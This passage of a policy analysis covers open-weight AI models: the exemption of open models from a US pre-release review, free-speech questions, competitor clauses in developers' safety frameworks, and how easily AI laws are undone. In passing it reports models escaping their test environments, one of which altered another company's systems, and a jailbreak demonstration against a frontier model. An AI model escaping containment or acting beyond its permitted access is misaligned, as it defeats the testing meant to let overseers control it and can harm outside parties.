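Suppose, with invented figures, that two developers each have a new model that will sell for 300 days. Developer A would earn $3 million a day from hosted access and Developer B would earn $1 million. If either published the weights, other companies could also host the model and undercut the developer's price. Developer B would lose less because it also sells the chips that people would use to run the model.

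| Value to the developer | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting with no review | $900 million | $300 million |
| Hosting after a 30-day review | $810 million | $270 million |
| Publishing the weights at once | $200 million | $280 million |
| Better choice with no review | Host | Host |
| Better choice if only closed models face review | Host | Publish |

If $H$ is the value of hosting without a review, $c$ the cost of the review and $P$ the value of publishing, exempting open models changes the decision only when

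$$H - c < P < H$$

If officials reviewed open models too, and the delay also cost Developer B a tenth of the value of publishing, Developer B would earn $252 million by publishing, so it would go back to hosting.

The example probably overstates the cost. Thirty days is the maximum, customers may postpone purchases instead of cancelling them, and a developer can use the time for its own tests. It can also decline the review, although Xinhua reported that some in the industry thought this risky. But a developer that takes part also gives up some control over who gets early access, because the government helps select those trusted partners under the June order, according to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

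A company that makes its money by selling access to its models would lose much more revenue by publishing the weights than by delaying a release for a month. The open-source exemption is more likely to matter to a company such as Meta, which has published the weights of some models and kept others closed.

### The coalition for open weights

On 24 July 2026, 32 companies and organisations issued a joint statement urging American policymakers to support open-weight models and avoid premature restrictions. The signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, IBM, Meta, OpenAI, Hugging Face and the Linux Foundation, according to Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026). Eleven days later, officials showed companies a review framework that left out open models.

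*US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) attributes the exclusion partly to a campaign by Nvidia and the newly formed Little Tech Association to stop officials from imposing export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models. The coalition therefore existed before the exemption and is at least as much a cause of it as a result. But the coalition's members now have something specific to defend if officials try to extend the review.

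Universities and non-profits belong to this movement too. In September the Open Source Initiative's *We Must Open the Frontier* (2026) endorsed a statement by the Open Forum for AI, a group led by Carnegie Mellon University, that called for more investment in American open models. In Finnemore and Sikkink's terms, these groups are norm entrepreneurs for openness. The corporate signatories are harder to classify because Nvidia, Microsoft, IBM, Meta and OpenAI had all promised in the Seoul commitments not to deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below their own thresholds. Supporting open models is consistent with that promise as long as the companies apply those thresholds to the weights they publish.

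### The case for treating open models differently

A developer that publishes its model's weights cannot monitor users it doesn't know about, suspend them or switch off their copies. A law that requires every developer to do these things can therefore ban open models by accident, while companies that host their models can still comply. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) argues that export controls, licensing and uncertain liability all favour closed developers in this way.

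Open weights also have benefits. A hospital can adapt a model to its own work without sending patients' records to the developer. Auditors can inspect the model itself for hidden faults before anyone relies on it. By August 2025, people had shared over 160,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models and 140,000 of Meta's Llama, according to AI Frontiers. The 32 signatories add that defenders need models comparable to the advanced AI that attackers increasingly use, and that depending on a few closed models creates single points of failure.

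The economic evidence is indirect. Özcan and colleagues cite an estimate that open-source software will contribute about 2.2% to national economies in the long run, but they found few studies of open-weight AI. The argument about competition doesn't depend on that figure. If only a few companies can offer capable models, they can raise prices or change terms, and their customers have no alternative. AI Frontiers calls this "digital feudalism".

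AI Frontiers also argues that powerful open models should be permitted by default, and that one should be restricted only when its risk is unacceptable and no measure with fewer drawbacks would reduce it. For example, software companies can patch flaws, and suppliers can control the ingredients of weapons. In August 2025 it judged that even the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages. That judgement no longer holds up, at least for hacking. In 2026 AI agents running on closed models broke into other organisations' systems. That July, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that the leading open-weight models were only four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities, according to *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026).

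Finally, the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) found in a joint November report that businesses across the American economy already use Chinese open-weight models, and that the United States lacks a competitive alternative at the price and performance the market demands. Hedlin argues from this that if American developers stopped publishing weights, people around the world would download Chinese models anyway, perhaps with worse safeguards. By continuing to publish, American developers could instead spread safeguards that are harder to remove. Washington would also be more credible in talks with Beijing if its proposed rules applied to American open models as well.

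This is a good reason for the United States to want safe open models of its own, but it doesn't justify exempting them from a safety test. Hedlin wants the government to set safety criteria for the models it supports.

### Testing before publication

MacCarthy agrees that banning open models would be a terrible idea but argues that officials should review their risks like those of any other model. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model, reached the internet during cybersecurity testing because an outside testing company had misconfigured the environment, and it altered another company's systems. In August Meta was planning to publish the weights of the next version. MacCarthy sees no sense in testing that version less rigorously just because its weights will be public. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, also escaped its test environment, according to security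 researchers, though it didn't break into anyone else's systems.

Reviewers can test an open model with its safeguards removed, as OpenAI did before it published gpt-oss. If the stripped model is dangerous, they have found a reason not to publish it, and if it is harmless, missing safeguards matter little. This answers the common objection that a review would be pointless because users can strip an open model's safeguards within minutes. MacCarthy gives a weaker reply, that people can also get round the safeguards of closed models by fine-tuning the models or distilling them into new ones. This understates the difference between open and closed models, since a company that hosts its model can watch for such attempts and stop many of them.

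MacCarthy also wants the government to ban models that fail their review. Critics say that such a ban would stop only law-abiding users, because published weights spread around the world in minutes. MacCarthy points out that the sites and cloud services most people would use to obtain or run a banned model are within reach of American law. Enforcing the ban through those services, like takedowns, would mainly deter casual users. The ban would be much easier to enforce before publication, when only the developer has the files, which is a strong argument for including open models in pre-release review.

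Even AI Frontiers accepts that governments could, if necessary, require developers to get an outside evaluation before release, share the findings with government testing bodies, and document a decision that accounts for the risks. A developer can do all of this while it still has sole control of the weights, so the White House exclusion goes further than AI Frontiers' defence of openness requires.

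### Openness with conditions

The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, published in October 2026, proposes a condition on the antitrust safe harbour that the leading laboratories have requested from Congress. The safe harbour would protect laboratories from liability when they cooperate against security threats such as the theft and distillation of their models. In return, a laboratory that used it would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each had passed an independent risk evaluation. The institute argues that laboratories currently keep even their older models closed, partly because they fear distillation, and that American open releases are too irregular for software developers to plan around.

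The bargain would put both norms into one rule. It would require independent evaluation, which is stricter than the state laws, because they let a developer judge its own model. But it would also require laboratories to publish on a schedule, which no existing exemption does. An evaluator who failed a model would delay a release that customers were waiting for. The proposal would protect restraint only if a laboratory could miss a release date for safety reasons without losing its antitrust protection.

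Hedlin suggests that the government instead promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open-weight models meet set standards of performance and safety, and pay only on delivery. A developer could still publish a model that failed the standards, but it would not receive the payment. Özcan and colleagues would tie each step towards full release to demonstrated safety. Neither plan needs an exemption from safety duties.

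### Publishing weights and the First Amendment

In the United States, a ban on publishing weights might violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which stop publication in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. If publishing weights counts as speech, the Constitution may require something like an open-source exemption.

The closest precedent concerns encryption. In the 1990s the State Department refused to let Daniel Bernstein publish the source code of an encryption program called Snuffle or a paper describing it, according to Lawfare. A federal district court ruled in his favour and held that source code was speech, like mathematical or musical notation. The dispute never reached the Supreme Court, so other courts don't have to follow the ruling.

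Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. They read the appeal ruling in Bernstein's case as denying protection to object code, the version of a program written for machines. Weights seem closer to object code than to source code, since they are billions of numbers that nobody reads for their meaning. Mark and Scher also think that a licensing scheme for model releases could be constitutional even if models are protected, because it would include procedural safeguards for developers. They put limits on hosted access in the same legal category as limits on open release, so their analysis gives no constitutional reason to exempt only open models.

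Advocates of openness disagree. The Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024), submitted to a federal agency studying open weights, argues that the First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict the publication and use of open models. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) argues that the amendment also protects what models write. If courts accept that, a challenger could argue that a ban on releasing weights also suppresses what people would have written with the model. Researchers also publish weights to show one another their results, which makes publication at least partly expressive.

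Salib, a legal scholar, takes a position in between, arguing that a model's output is not itself protected speech because no protected speaker is communicating. On this view, the First Amendment still applies, but less stringently, when the government regulates tools that help people speak or listen, such as loudspeakers. Under that standard, a ban limited to models that fail a weapons test would be easier to defend than a ban on all large open models.

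A court applying the strictest test would require a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. The government could easily show that publication is irreversible, but it would find it harder to show immediate harm, because the harm would depend on what unknown people later did with the weights. California's SB 53 mostly avoids the problem because it doesn't provide for orders blocking a release. The original RAISE Act let the state ask a court to block a deployment, and an order against publishing weights would have raised the question directly.

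The dispute may soon reach the courts. The policy writer Dean Ball, quoted in thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #5*, has called for test cases to establish that creating, distributing and using frontier AI is protected expression. He thinks the claim needs a better argument than "code is speech".

### Evidence from release decisions

For two well-known release decisions, developers gave reasons that have little to do with exemptions. According to AI Frontiers, OpenAI approved gpt-oss partly because it was less capable than closed models such as GPT-5, which came out two days later. Meta delayed Llama Behemoth, its largest open model, and cited "novel safety concerns" as a reason to keep its most capable models closed.

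Companies may not state all their reasons, but the commercial ones also seem to outweigh anything an exemption offers. The leading laboratories fear distillation, and Hedlin reports that some open-weight companies struggle to raise money because investors see less profit in a free product. An exemption from a 30-day review or some European documentation would not solve either problem.

Meta's plan to publish the weights of the new version of Muse Spark seems to fit the argument better, because publishing them would apparently exempt the model from a review that could cover a closed version. But Meta had been publishing weights for years before the White House set up its review, so the plan is weak evidence that the exclusion changed anything.

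A company that announced a hosted launch and then switched to publishing the model after 4 August 2026 would be better evidence. In Europe, a cluster of open models just below $10^{25}$ training operations would suggest that developers were staying within the exemption, although staying below that threshold would also let them avoid the duties in Article 55. If a company removed a user limit from its licence to qualify for the exemption, that would show that the exemption affected its licence terms, but not its decision to publish. Internal documents would be more informative than any of these.

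The political effect of open-source exemptions is easier to see than their effect on costs. An organised coalition opposed restrictions on open models, and within two weeks officials presented a safety review that excluded those models. Any later attempt to include them will probably meet the same opposition.

### Exemptions with a ceiling

An open-source exemption can coexist with release restraint if it covers only models that are not capable enough to be dangerous. The EU sets such a limit by excluding models with systemic risk from its exemption. According to AI Frontiers, OpenAI and Meta were moving towards a similar practice in 2025, publishing models behind the frontier and keeping their most advanced ones closed.

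But a model doesn't become safer when the frontier moves past it. For hacking, a delay may be enough, since defenders can use the stronger closed model to find and fix flaws first. The best head start in *The Oracle's Gambit*, about five and a half months, is within the AI Security Institute's estimate of how far open models lag. For biological weapons, defenders have no equivalent of a software update. A model that could help a novice make a pathogen would be nearly as dangerous two years later, so the ceiling has to be a fixed level of capability.

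Defenders of openness will argue about where to put the ceiling. AI Frontiers calls existing thresholds arbitrary and warns of a "regulatory cliff", where a model just over the line exposes its developer to uncertain liability. In Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's terms, this is mostly a dispute over how to apply a norm of restraint, and such disputes can make a norm clearer. Excluding open models regardless of their capabilities would come closer to denying that the norm is valid. The White House's exclusion may not go that far, because Xinhua reported that open models could still face review if their capabilities increased sharply.

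## What happens to the rules when a rival publishes comparable weights?

Developers often leave themselves room to relax their rules when a rival releases a similar model. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the thirteen safety frameworks that existed in October 2025 took competitors' models into account: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. The EU's code of practice and California's SB 53 make it harder for developers to argue that a rival has already done the damage, but they may not apply to the developers most likely to publish first.

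### A game with two developers

Suppose two developers have equally dangerous models, and each must choose whether to publish its model's weights. If both withhold them, each earns 3. If one publishes alone, it earns 4 by taking customers from the other, which earns 1. If both publish, each earns 2. A government can charge a developer 1.5 for publishing, either in every case or only when the rival has not published.

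| What the developer does | Earnings if the rival withholds | Earnings if the rival publishes |
|---|---|---|
| Withholds | 3 | 1 |
| Publishes, no penalty | 4 | 2 |
| Publishes, fixed penalty | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Publishes, penalty waived once the rival has published | 2.5 | 2 |

With no penalty, a developer gets a higher payoff by publishing, whatever its rival does. Both therefore publish and get 2, although each would get 3 if both withheld. With the fixed penalty, withholding gives the higher payoff in both cases: 3 instead of 2.5 if the rival withholds, and 1 instead of 0.5 if the rival publishes.

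Under the waiver, the best choice depends on the rival. Both withholding is stable, because a developer that published alone would earn 2.5 instead of 3. Both publishing is also stable, because a developer that withheld alone would earn 1 instead of 2. If a developer thinks its rival will publish with probability $p$, withholding is the better bet only when

$$3(1-p) + p > 2.5(1-p) + 2p$$

which means $p < 1/3$. A penalty of 3 would raise the limit to two thirds. But no penalty would be enough for a developer that was certain its rival would publish, because it would expect not to pay.

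Now add a third developer that the law does not cover, and assume its release harms the others as much as a rival's would. The third developer always does better by publishing, so it publishes. Under the waiver, each covered developer can earn 1 by withholding or 2 by publishing, so both publish. Under the fixed penalty, each can earn 1 by withholding or 0.5 by publishing, so both keep their weights private. A single uncovered developer can therefore lead the covered developers to publish under the conditional rule but not under the fixed one.

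The waiver looks better if the developers move in turn. The first developer to publish frees the others to follow, and once they do, the first ends up with 2 instead of the 3 it had before. This might deter even the uncovered developer, but only if it expects the others to follow and would mind if they did. Chinese companies have published weights for years while Anthropic has kept its own private, so they have little reason to fear that Anthropic would publish in response.

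The game also leaves out the public. Once the third developer has published, anyone can use the dangerous ability, and a second set of weights may add little harm. The fixed penalty would then burden two careful companies heavily for perhaps a small gain in safety. This is the best argument for competitor clauses, but its strength depends on what each clause allows.

### Anthropic's three scenarios

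When Anthropic dropped its pause commitment, it kept some narrower promises that depend on what its competitors do. These promises appear in an appendix to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The first two rows below concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the company's threshold for automated AI research.

| Scenario | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close | Require a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, and delay development and deployment until it has one or loses its lead |
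| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | Match or exceed their overall protection, and delay until it can |
| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

Under the old policy, Anthropic's duties could shrink if its rivals were careless, but in these scenarios they grow if its rivals are careful. Williams and Freund describe this as a change of starting point. Anthropic now starts with weaker future safeguards and adds to them if its competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead.

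The starting point matters in a game with two stable outcomes. If every company waits for strong evidence that the others are being careful before being careful itself, they may all wait indefinitely. Anthropic concedes that it often won't have enough information to tell whether a scenario applies.

If a rival publishes the weights of a highly capable model, neither of Anthropic's promises to delay applies. The first ends because Anthropic has lost its lead. The second doesn't apply because the rival can't control the downloaded copies and so can hardly argue that it has contained the risk. Anthropic would still have to keep its ASL-3 protections on models that could help people make chemical or biological weapons. If it justified going ahead partly by the risk that rivals already posed, its Risk Report would have to compare its models and safeguards with theirs and describe what it had done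 to press for regulation. The appendix adds that Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too.

These promises began to matter in practice in November 2026, when Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. If OpenAI or Google was close behind, the first promise did not apply, and the second depended on what Anthropic could find out about their safeguards. Anthropic called that month's training delay voluntary, so it apparently did not think either promise required the delay.

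### OpenAI's conditions

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) deals with a rival's release more directly. If another developer releases a system with "High" or "Critical" capability but without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires for that type of capability. It must first "rigorously confirm" what the rival has done and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support the claim that they are.

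The duty to stay more protective means little when the rival has published its weights, because almost any filter on OpenAI's servers would be stronger than safeguards that users can remove. On this reading, OpenAI could weaken the filters on its hosted models after a rival's release. Its own weights, if published, would be no better protected than the rival's, so OpenAI could hardly use the clause to publish them unless it showed that its built-in safeguards were harder to remove.

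OpenAI may be able to relax its safeguard requirements without publicly acknowledging it. When its internal safety group decides whether a model's safeguards are good enough, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", among other factors, so a rival's release could affect that judgement.

The wording may change, because OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, most of which dates from December 2023 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company's reason was that its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds described in the framework.

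### Fixed and moving baselines

A rival's release can also affect whether a company counts its own model as dangerous, if the company measures danger against the tools currently available. OpenAI sets its "High" threshold for biological weapons by how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic suggests a similar baseline for novel weapons, a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Later releases can't change these baselines, so a model that crosses the threshold stays above it no matter how many similar models other companies publish.

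Williams and colleagues report that Meta's 2025 framework treats a model as critical only if the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe that would not happen without it. If another company published an equally dangerous model, Meta's model would no longer be unique, even though it had not changed. The rule would then no longer apply, so Meta would not have to waive it. Microsoft also compares its models with other available tools, including open-weight models. Amazon compares its models with publicly available research and existing tools, which might include open-weight models.

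Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google takes rivals' models into account when deciding whether a risk is acceptable. If other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, Google expects its own release to add little risk of misuse. It can also accept weaker protection for its weights than it normally recommends, if that protection matches what similar models have. A model with public weights has no protection against copying, so once a rival publishes comparable weights, almost any level of security would qualify.

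Google can also set aside its recommended security if it judges that "the benefits of the open release of model weights outweigh the risks", so the recommendation is not an implied promise to keep the weights private. Unlike OpenAI's terms, Google's do not require the company to stay more careful than the rival. In an earlier version, from February 2025, Google DeepMind wrote that whether it adopted its protocols at all might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It removed that line in September.

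### Can a company judge that a rival has made its safeguards pointless?

According to Williams and colleagues, a company that wants to relax its safeguards in response to a rival has to establish that the rival's model has crossed a dangerous threshold, that the rival's safeguards are weaker than its own, and that relaxing its own would not meaningfully raise the total risk. They doubt that companies can do this reliably. In 2025, Anthropic was unsure whether its own Claude Opus 4 had crossed a threshold, and companies keep many of their safeguards confidential.

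The first two steps are much easier when the rival has published its weights. Anyone can download the model, test it and see how easily its safeguards can be removed. So an open-weight release is the event most likely to satisfy a condition like OpenAI's.

The effect on total risk is still hard to judge. A terrorist needs only one capable model, so a second one that is no better at helping make weapons may add little risk. But the number of accidents probably grows with the number of users. Combining two models with different strengths can also cause harm that neither could cause alone. A model that matches a closed one on general tests may be much worse at virology, in which case the two are not comparable for judging biological risk.

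The same reasoning becomes more dangerous when many companies use it. Williams and colleagues warn that one defector could cause several others to lower their safeguards at once, as in the game with an uncovered developer. Safeguards could also decline gradually. If each of twelve releases raises the existing risk by 5%, the total risk rises by about 80%, since $1.05^{12} \approx 1.80$, although no company accepted an increase of more than 5%.

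European transport regulators use comparisons in the opposite way, requiring a new system to be at least as safe as the existing state of the art. Williams and colleagues add that an aviation company could hardly persuade a regulator to let it cut safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. The analogy works better for accidents than for misuse. An airline's maintenance protects its own passengers whatever other airlines do, whereas a filter against weapons research protects few people if the researcher can use another model.

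Competitor clauses ought to treat publishing weights differently from relaxing a filter, which a company can reverse the next day. OpenAI's clause does this in effect, by requiring stronger protection than the rival's. Google's clause allows open release based on Google's own judgement of the benefits.

### Comparisons in the EU code and SB 53

The EU's code of practice exempts a model from its security commitment if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. The US export rule of January 2025 had a similar exemption. Both exemptions are fairly sensible, since a thief would gain little by stealing a model worse than a free one. A rival's release of an equally capable model would not be enough to trigger an exemption.

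A developer would gain much more if it could use the same comparison to justify releasing a dangerous model. Williams and colleagues find it unclear whether the code allows this.

The code also has a test for whether a model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. The reference model's risks must already count as acceptable, so a dangerous open-weight model would not qualify. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with the code and SB 53, OpenAI uses the test to decide when it can skip a six-monthly update to a model's safety report.

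That document has no clause that adjusts OpenAI's safeguards to its rivals'. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is above acceptable levels unless it adds enough safeguards. It would still have to keep this promise if it used the competitor clause in its voluntary framework, but it decides which risks are acceptable and can amend the document.

Under SB 53, a rival's release of comparable weights doesn't let a developer ignore the risk from information that is otherwise available only from that rival's model. The law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people can get elsewhere in a similar form, but only "from a source other than a foundation model". A developer can, for example, ignore the risk that its model will repeat what a microbiology textbook already explains.

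A developer could still argue that its model would not "materially contribute" to an attack that another model would have made possible anyway. The definition also determines only which risks a company's framework must address. A company that uses a competitor clause in its framework is following that framework, as SB 53 requires.

| Rule | Effect of a rival publishing comparable weights |
|---|---|
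| Anthropic's policy | Both promises to delay lapse, but ASL-3 protections remain |
| OpenAI's voluntary framework | Safeguards may fall if they remain stronger than the rival's |
| Google's framework | Safeguards and security may fall, and Google may publish if it judges that the benefits outweigh the risks |
| Meta's 2025 framework | The model may stop counting as critical |
| EU code of practice | Security duties end only if the published model is more capable; the effect on release decisions is unclear |
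| California SB 53 | The definition of catastrophic risk stays the same, and the company's framework decides the rest |

### Kimi K3, Qwen and the thresholds

The uncovered developer in the game has real counterparts. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios in August 2026 that there was "a huge overlap" between the best open-source models and the best Chinese ones. Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen are two of the most advanced of these models. Neither company signed the Seoul commitments, and neither had published a safety framework by October 2025.

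The laws might not cover their models either, because coverage depends mainly on training compute. Many large models use only some of their weights for each token, a design called mixture of experts, so they need less computing than their total size suggests. Suppose, with invented figures, that such a model uses 50 billion weights at a time and trains on 30 trillion tokens:

$$6 \times (5 \times 10^{10}) \times (3 \times 10^{13}) = 9 \times 10^{24}$$

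That is just below the EU's threshold for systemic risk and less than a tenth of the threshold in the three US states.

| Training operations | EU safety duties | Duties in California, New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Below $10^{25}$ | Only if the Commission designates the model | None |
| $10^{25}$ to $10^{26}$ | Yes | None |
| Above $10^{26}$ | Yes | A report on each new model, and a safety framework if revenue exceeds $500 million |

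SB 53 counts affiliates' revenue toward its $500 million threshold, so Alibaba would easily exceed it, while a start-up such as Moonshot might not. If both trained models above $10^{26}$ operations, Alibaba would have to publish a framework and follow it, while Moonshot might have to publish only a short report on each model.

Foreign developers are not exempt from SB 53 or the EU's rules, but enforcing the rules against them is harder. California would need a court with authority over the company and some way to collect the penalty. Alibaba, which does business in many countries, would risk more by ignoring a fine than a smaller company with no staff or assets in Europe or the United States.

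### Hosts and export controls

American officials have therefore considered restricting the companies that give people access to Chinese models. Axios reports that in 2025 the Trump administration considered an executive order that would let US companies host these models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any resulting breaches. The Commerce Department also considered using its Entity List, which would effectively bar Americans from accessing the models without a licence. Other agencies considered an advisory discouraging their use.

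Rules for hosts could change a foreign publisher's payoffs without applying to it directly. If losing American customers lowered the uncovered developer's payoff by more than 1, publishing alone would give it less than the 3 it would get if everyone withheld. But a developer that publishes for prestige, or mainly serves customers elsewhere, might not care about losing American customers.

SB 53 puts its duties on whoever trained the model, so a company that only hosts Kimi K3 has no duties under it. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes that governments require services that host and run models to secure the systems they control. This would cover American hosts of Chinese models, which compete with OpenAI, but a host could meet the requirement and still offer a dangerous model.

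Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after a model's weights are published if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. Export controls work far more directly on closed models. After the June 2026 directive on Mythos and Fable, Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide. The government's strongest controls therefore fall on companies that have kept their weights private.

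### Has anyone relaxed in response?

Anthropic and OpenAI both changed their rules or practices in 2026, but neither is a clear example of a company relaxing them because a rival had published weights. Anthropic's February rewrite came closest, but the company justified it by what competitors might do, not by a release that had already happened. In terms of the game, Anthropic acted on a higher estimate of $p$, so a conditional promise can weaken before any rival publishes.

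OpenAI became stricter. In August it paused about two weeks of training on models it was preparing to deploy, Constantin reports. It also made a new form of monitoring mandatory for its most capable training runs, which required roughly 20% more computing. On 1 September it announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for hacking and needed stronger safeguards. OpenAI was responding to its own models' abilities and to the break-in at Hugging Face, so these steps are weak evidence of how it would react to a rival.

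Outsiders might not notice if Google or Meta relaxed its rules, so silence from either company is weak evidence that it hasn't. OpenAI has promised to announce any use of its competitor clause, but the terms on which Google accepts risks include no such promise. Meta's rules might relax without any decision to announce, because its baseline moves.

A clearer test may come between January and April 2027, when someone could publish weights comparable to Astra's if the AI Security Institute's estimate that open-weight models lag four to seven months behind in hacking holds for Astra. OpenAI's current definition of "Critical" for hacking depends on what a model can do to well-defended systems, not on what other models can do, so Astra's rating should stay the same. OpenAI would then have to decide whether to keep the full safeguards on abilities that anyone could get by downloading another model.

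## How easily can the laws themselves be undone?

Even if a rule stays in force after a rival's release, the government that made it can postpone it, rewrite it or stop enforcing it. Since the start of 2025, governments have dropped an export rule, lifted an order against two Anthropic models, postponed part of the EU AI Act and rewritten laws in New York and Colorado. Members of Congress have also tried several times to override state AI laws, so far without success.

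### Six routes, ranked by effort

| Route | Whose agreement it takes | Nearest case |
|---|---|---|
| Non-enforcement | The official who enforces the rule | US export rule on model weights, May 2025 |
| Executive withdrawal | The president or a cabinet secretary | Directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 |
| Delay | A legislature, and in the US usually a governor or the president | EU rules for high-risk systems, 2026 |
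| Amendment | The same | New York's RAISE Act, March 2026 |
| Repeal | The same | Colorado's AI Act, replaced in May 2026 |
| Preemption | Both houses of Congress and the president, or a court that finds a conflict with existing federal law | None completed |

The easiest way to undo a law is not to enforce it, because nobody has to change the text. The Trump administration undid the export rule this way in May 2025. Under California's SB 53, only the Attorney General can seek penalties from a developer that breaks its own safety framework, so one person could make the duty to follow the framework ineffective by never bringing a case. Outsiders would find it hard to tell such a decision from a slow investigation.

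Delaying, amending or repealing a law takes roughly the same number of votes, but a delay is the easiest to defend because lawmakers can postpone a law and still say they support it. Federal preemption is the hardest to pass because most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to overcome a filibuster, but a single federal law could displace the laws of California, New York and Illinois.

An easy way to suspend a law does more damage to a ban on publishing model weights than to most other laws. One official can usually restore what another suspends, but a single month without enforcement could be enough to defeat the ban, because weights published in that month can't be recalled.

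### Eighteen days without Fable and Mythos

In June 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two frontier models without a law written for the purpose. In a letter on 12 June, it ordered the company to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer that day. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter cited national security authorities but did not explain the concern.

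Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Mythos lacks some of Fable's safeguards for general use and had a more limited release, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. The firm describes the directive as the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model. Under export law, giving a foreign national access to controlled technology can count as an export even inside the United States, which is why the order applied inside Anthropic's offices.

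Anthropic believed that somebody had shown officials a "jailbreak", a way round Fable's safeguards. It said the method amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix the flaws. The demonstration found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. Anthropic also said it had tested the safeguards for thousands of hours before launch with the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and others, and that no tester had found a jailbreak that worked universally. It argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, developers could hardly release any new frontier model.

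This account comes from a company with a product to defend, and officials may have known more than they told it. But the government's silence made the directive a weaker form of restraint, because other developers could not learn from it which flaw would get a model withdrawn and so could not adjust their own releases.

About two weeks of talks followed. According to Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* attributes the reversal to safeguards that Anthropic added. On 30 June Lutnick told Anthropic that a licence was "no longer required" to export the models, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable returned worldwide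 the next day. Officials had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to the German broadcaster DW.

The directive's one great advantage was speed. If a government learns on a Friday afternoon that a developer is about to publish dangerous weights, it has no time to pass a law, but a letter might be enough. If the extra safeguards were useful, the order also made the model safer. But Lutnick could end the restraint as easily as his department had imposed it, and he would not have needed a safety reason. A trade deal or a change of secretary could also have ended it. Anthropic did not object to the government having such a power, but it asked for a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

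### Laws weakened before they applied

EU legislators took about eight months to postpone part of the AI Act. The Commission proposed the change in November 2025, when the technical standards that companies needed were running late, and the amendment was law by the end of July 2026. The main duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, had been due to start on 2 August 2026. They will now start in December 2027, or in August 2028 for AI built into products covered by other EU safety laws.

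The delay did not extend to the safety duties for general-purpose models, which became enforceable on 2 August 2026 as originally planned. The Commission can change the computing threshold for systemic risk without a new law, though Parliament or the member states can object. Raising the threshold far enough would exempt many models from Article 55 without changing the article's text.

Colorado's 2024 AI Act shows how a state can retreat from its own AI law, although the act covered discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending rather than the release of models. Legislators postponed the law from February to June 2026. Elon Musk's company xAI and the US Justice Department then challenged it in court. On 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notices to the people affected. The Electronic Privacy Information Center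 (EPIC), a civil liberties group, said the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The lawsuits may not have been decisive, since Polis had expressed reservations about the original law when he signed it.

The export rule, the EU's high-risk duties and Colorado's law all changed before companies had to comply, and New York's ban on unreasonably risky releases was in force for about a week at most. A law is probably easiest to weaken before companies have to comply. They have not yet paid to do so, nobody can point to a harm the law prevented, and changing it does not let a known offender escape. New York's amended law, which applies from January 2027, and the main duties in Illinois, which start in 2028, are still at this stage.

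### Attempts to displace state laws

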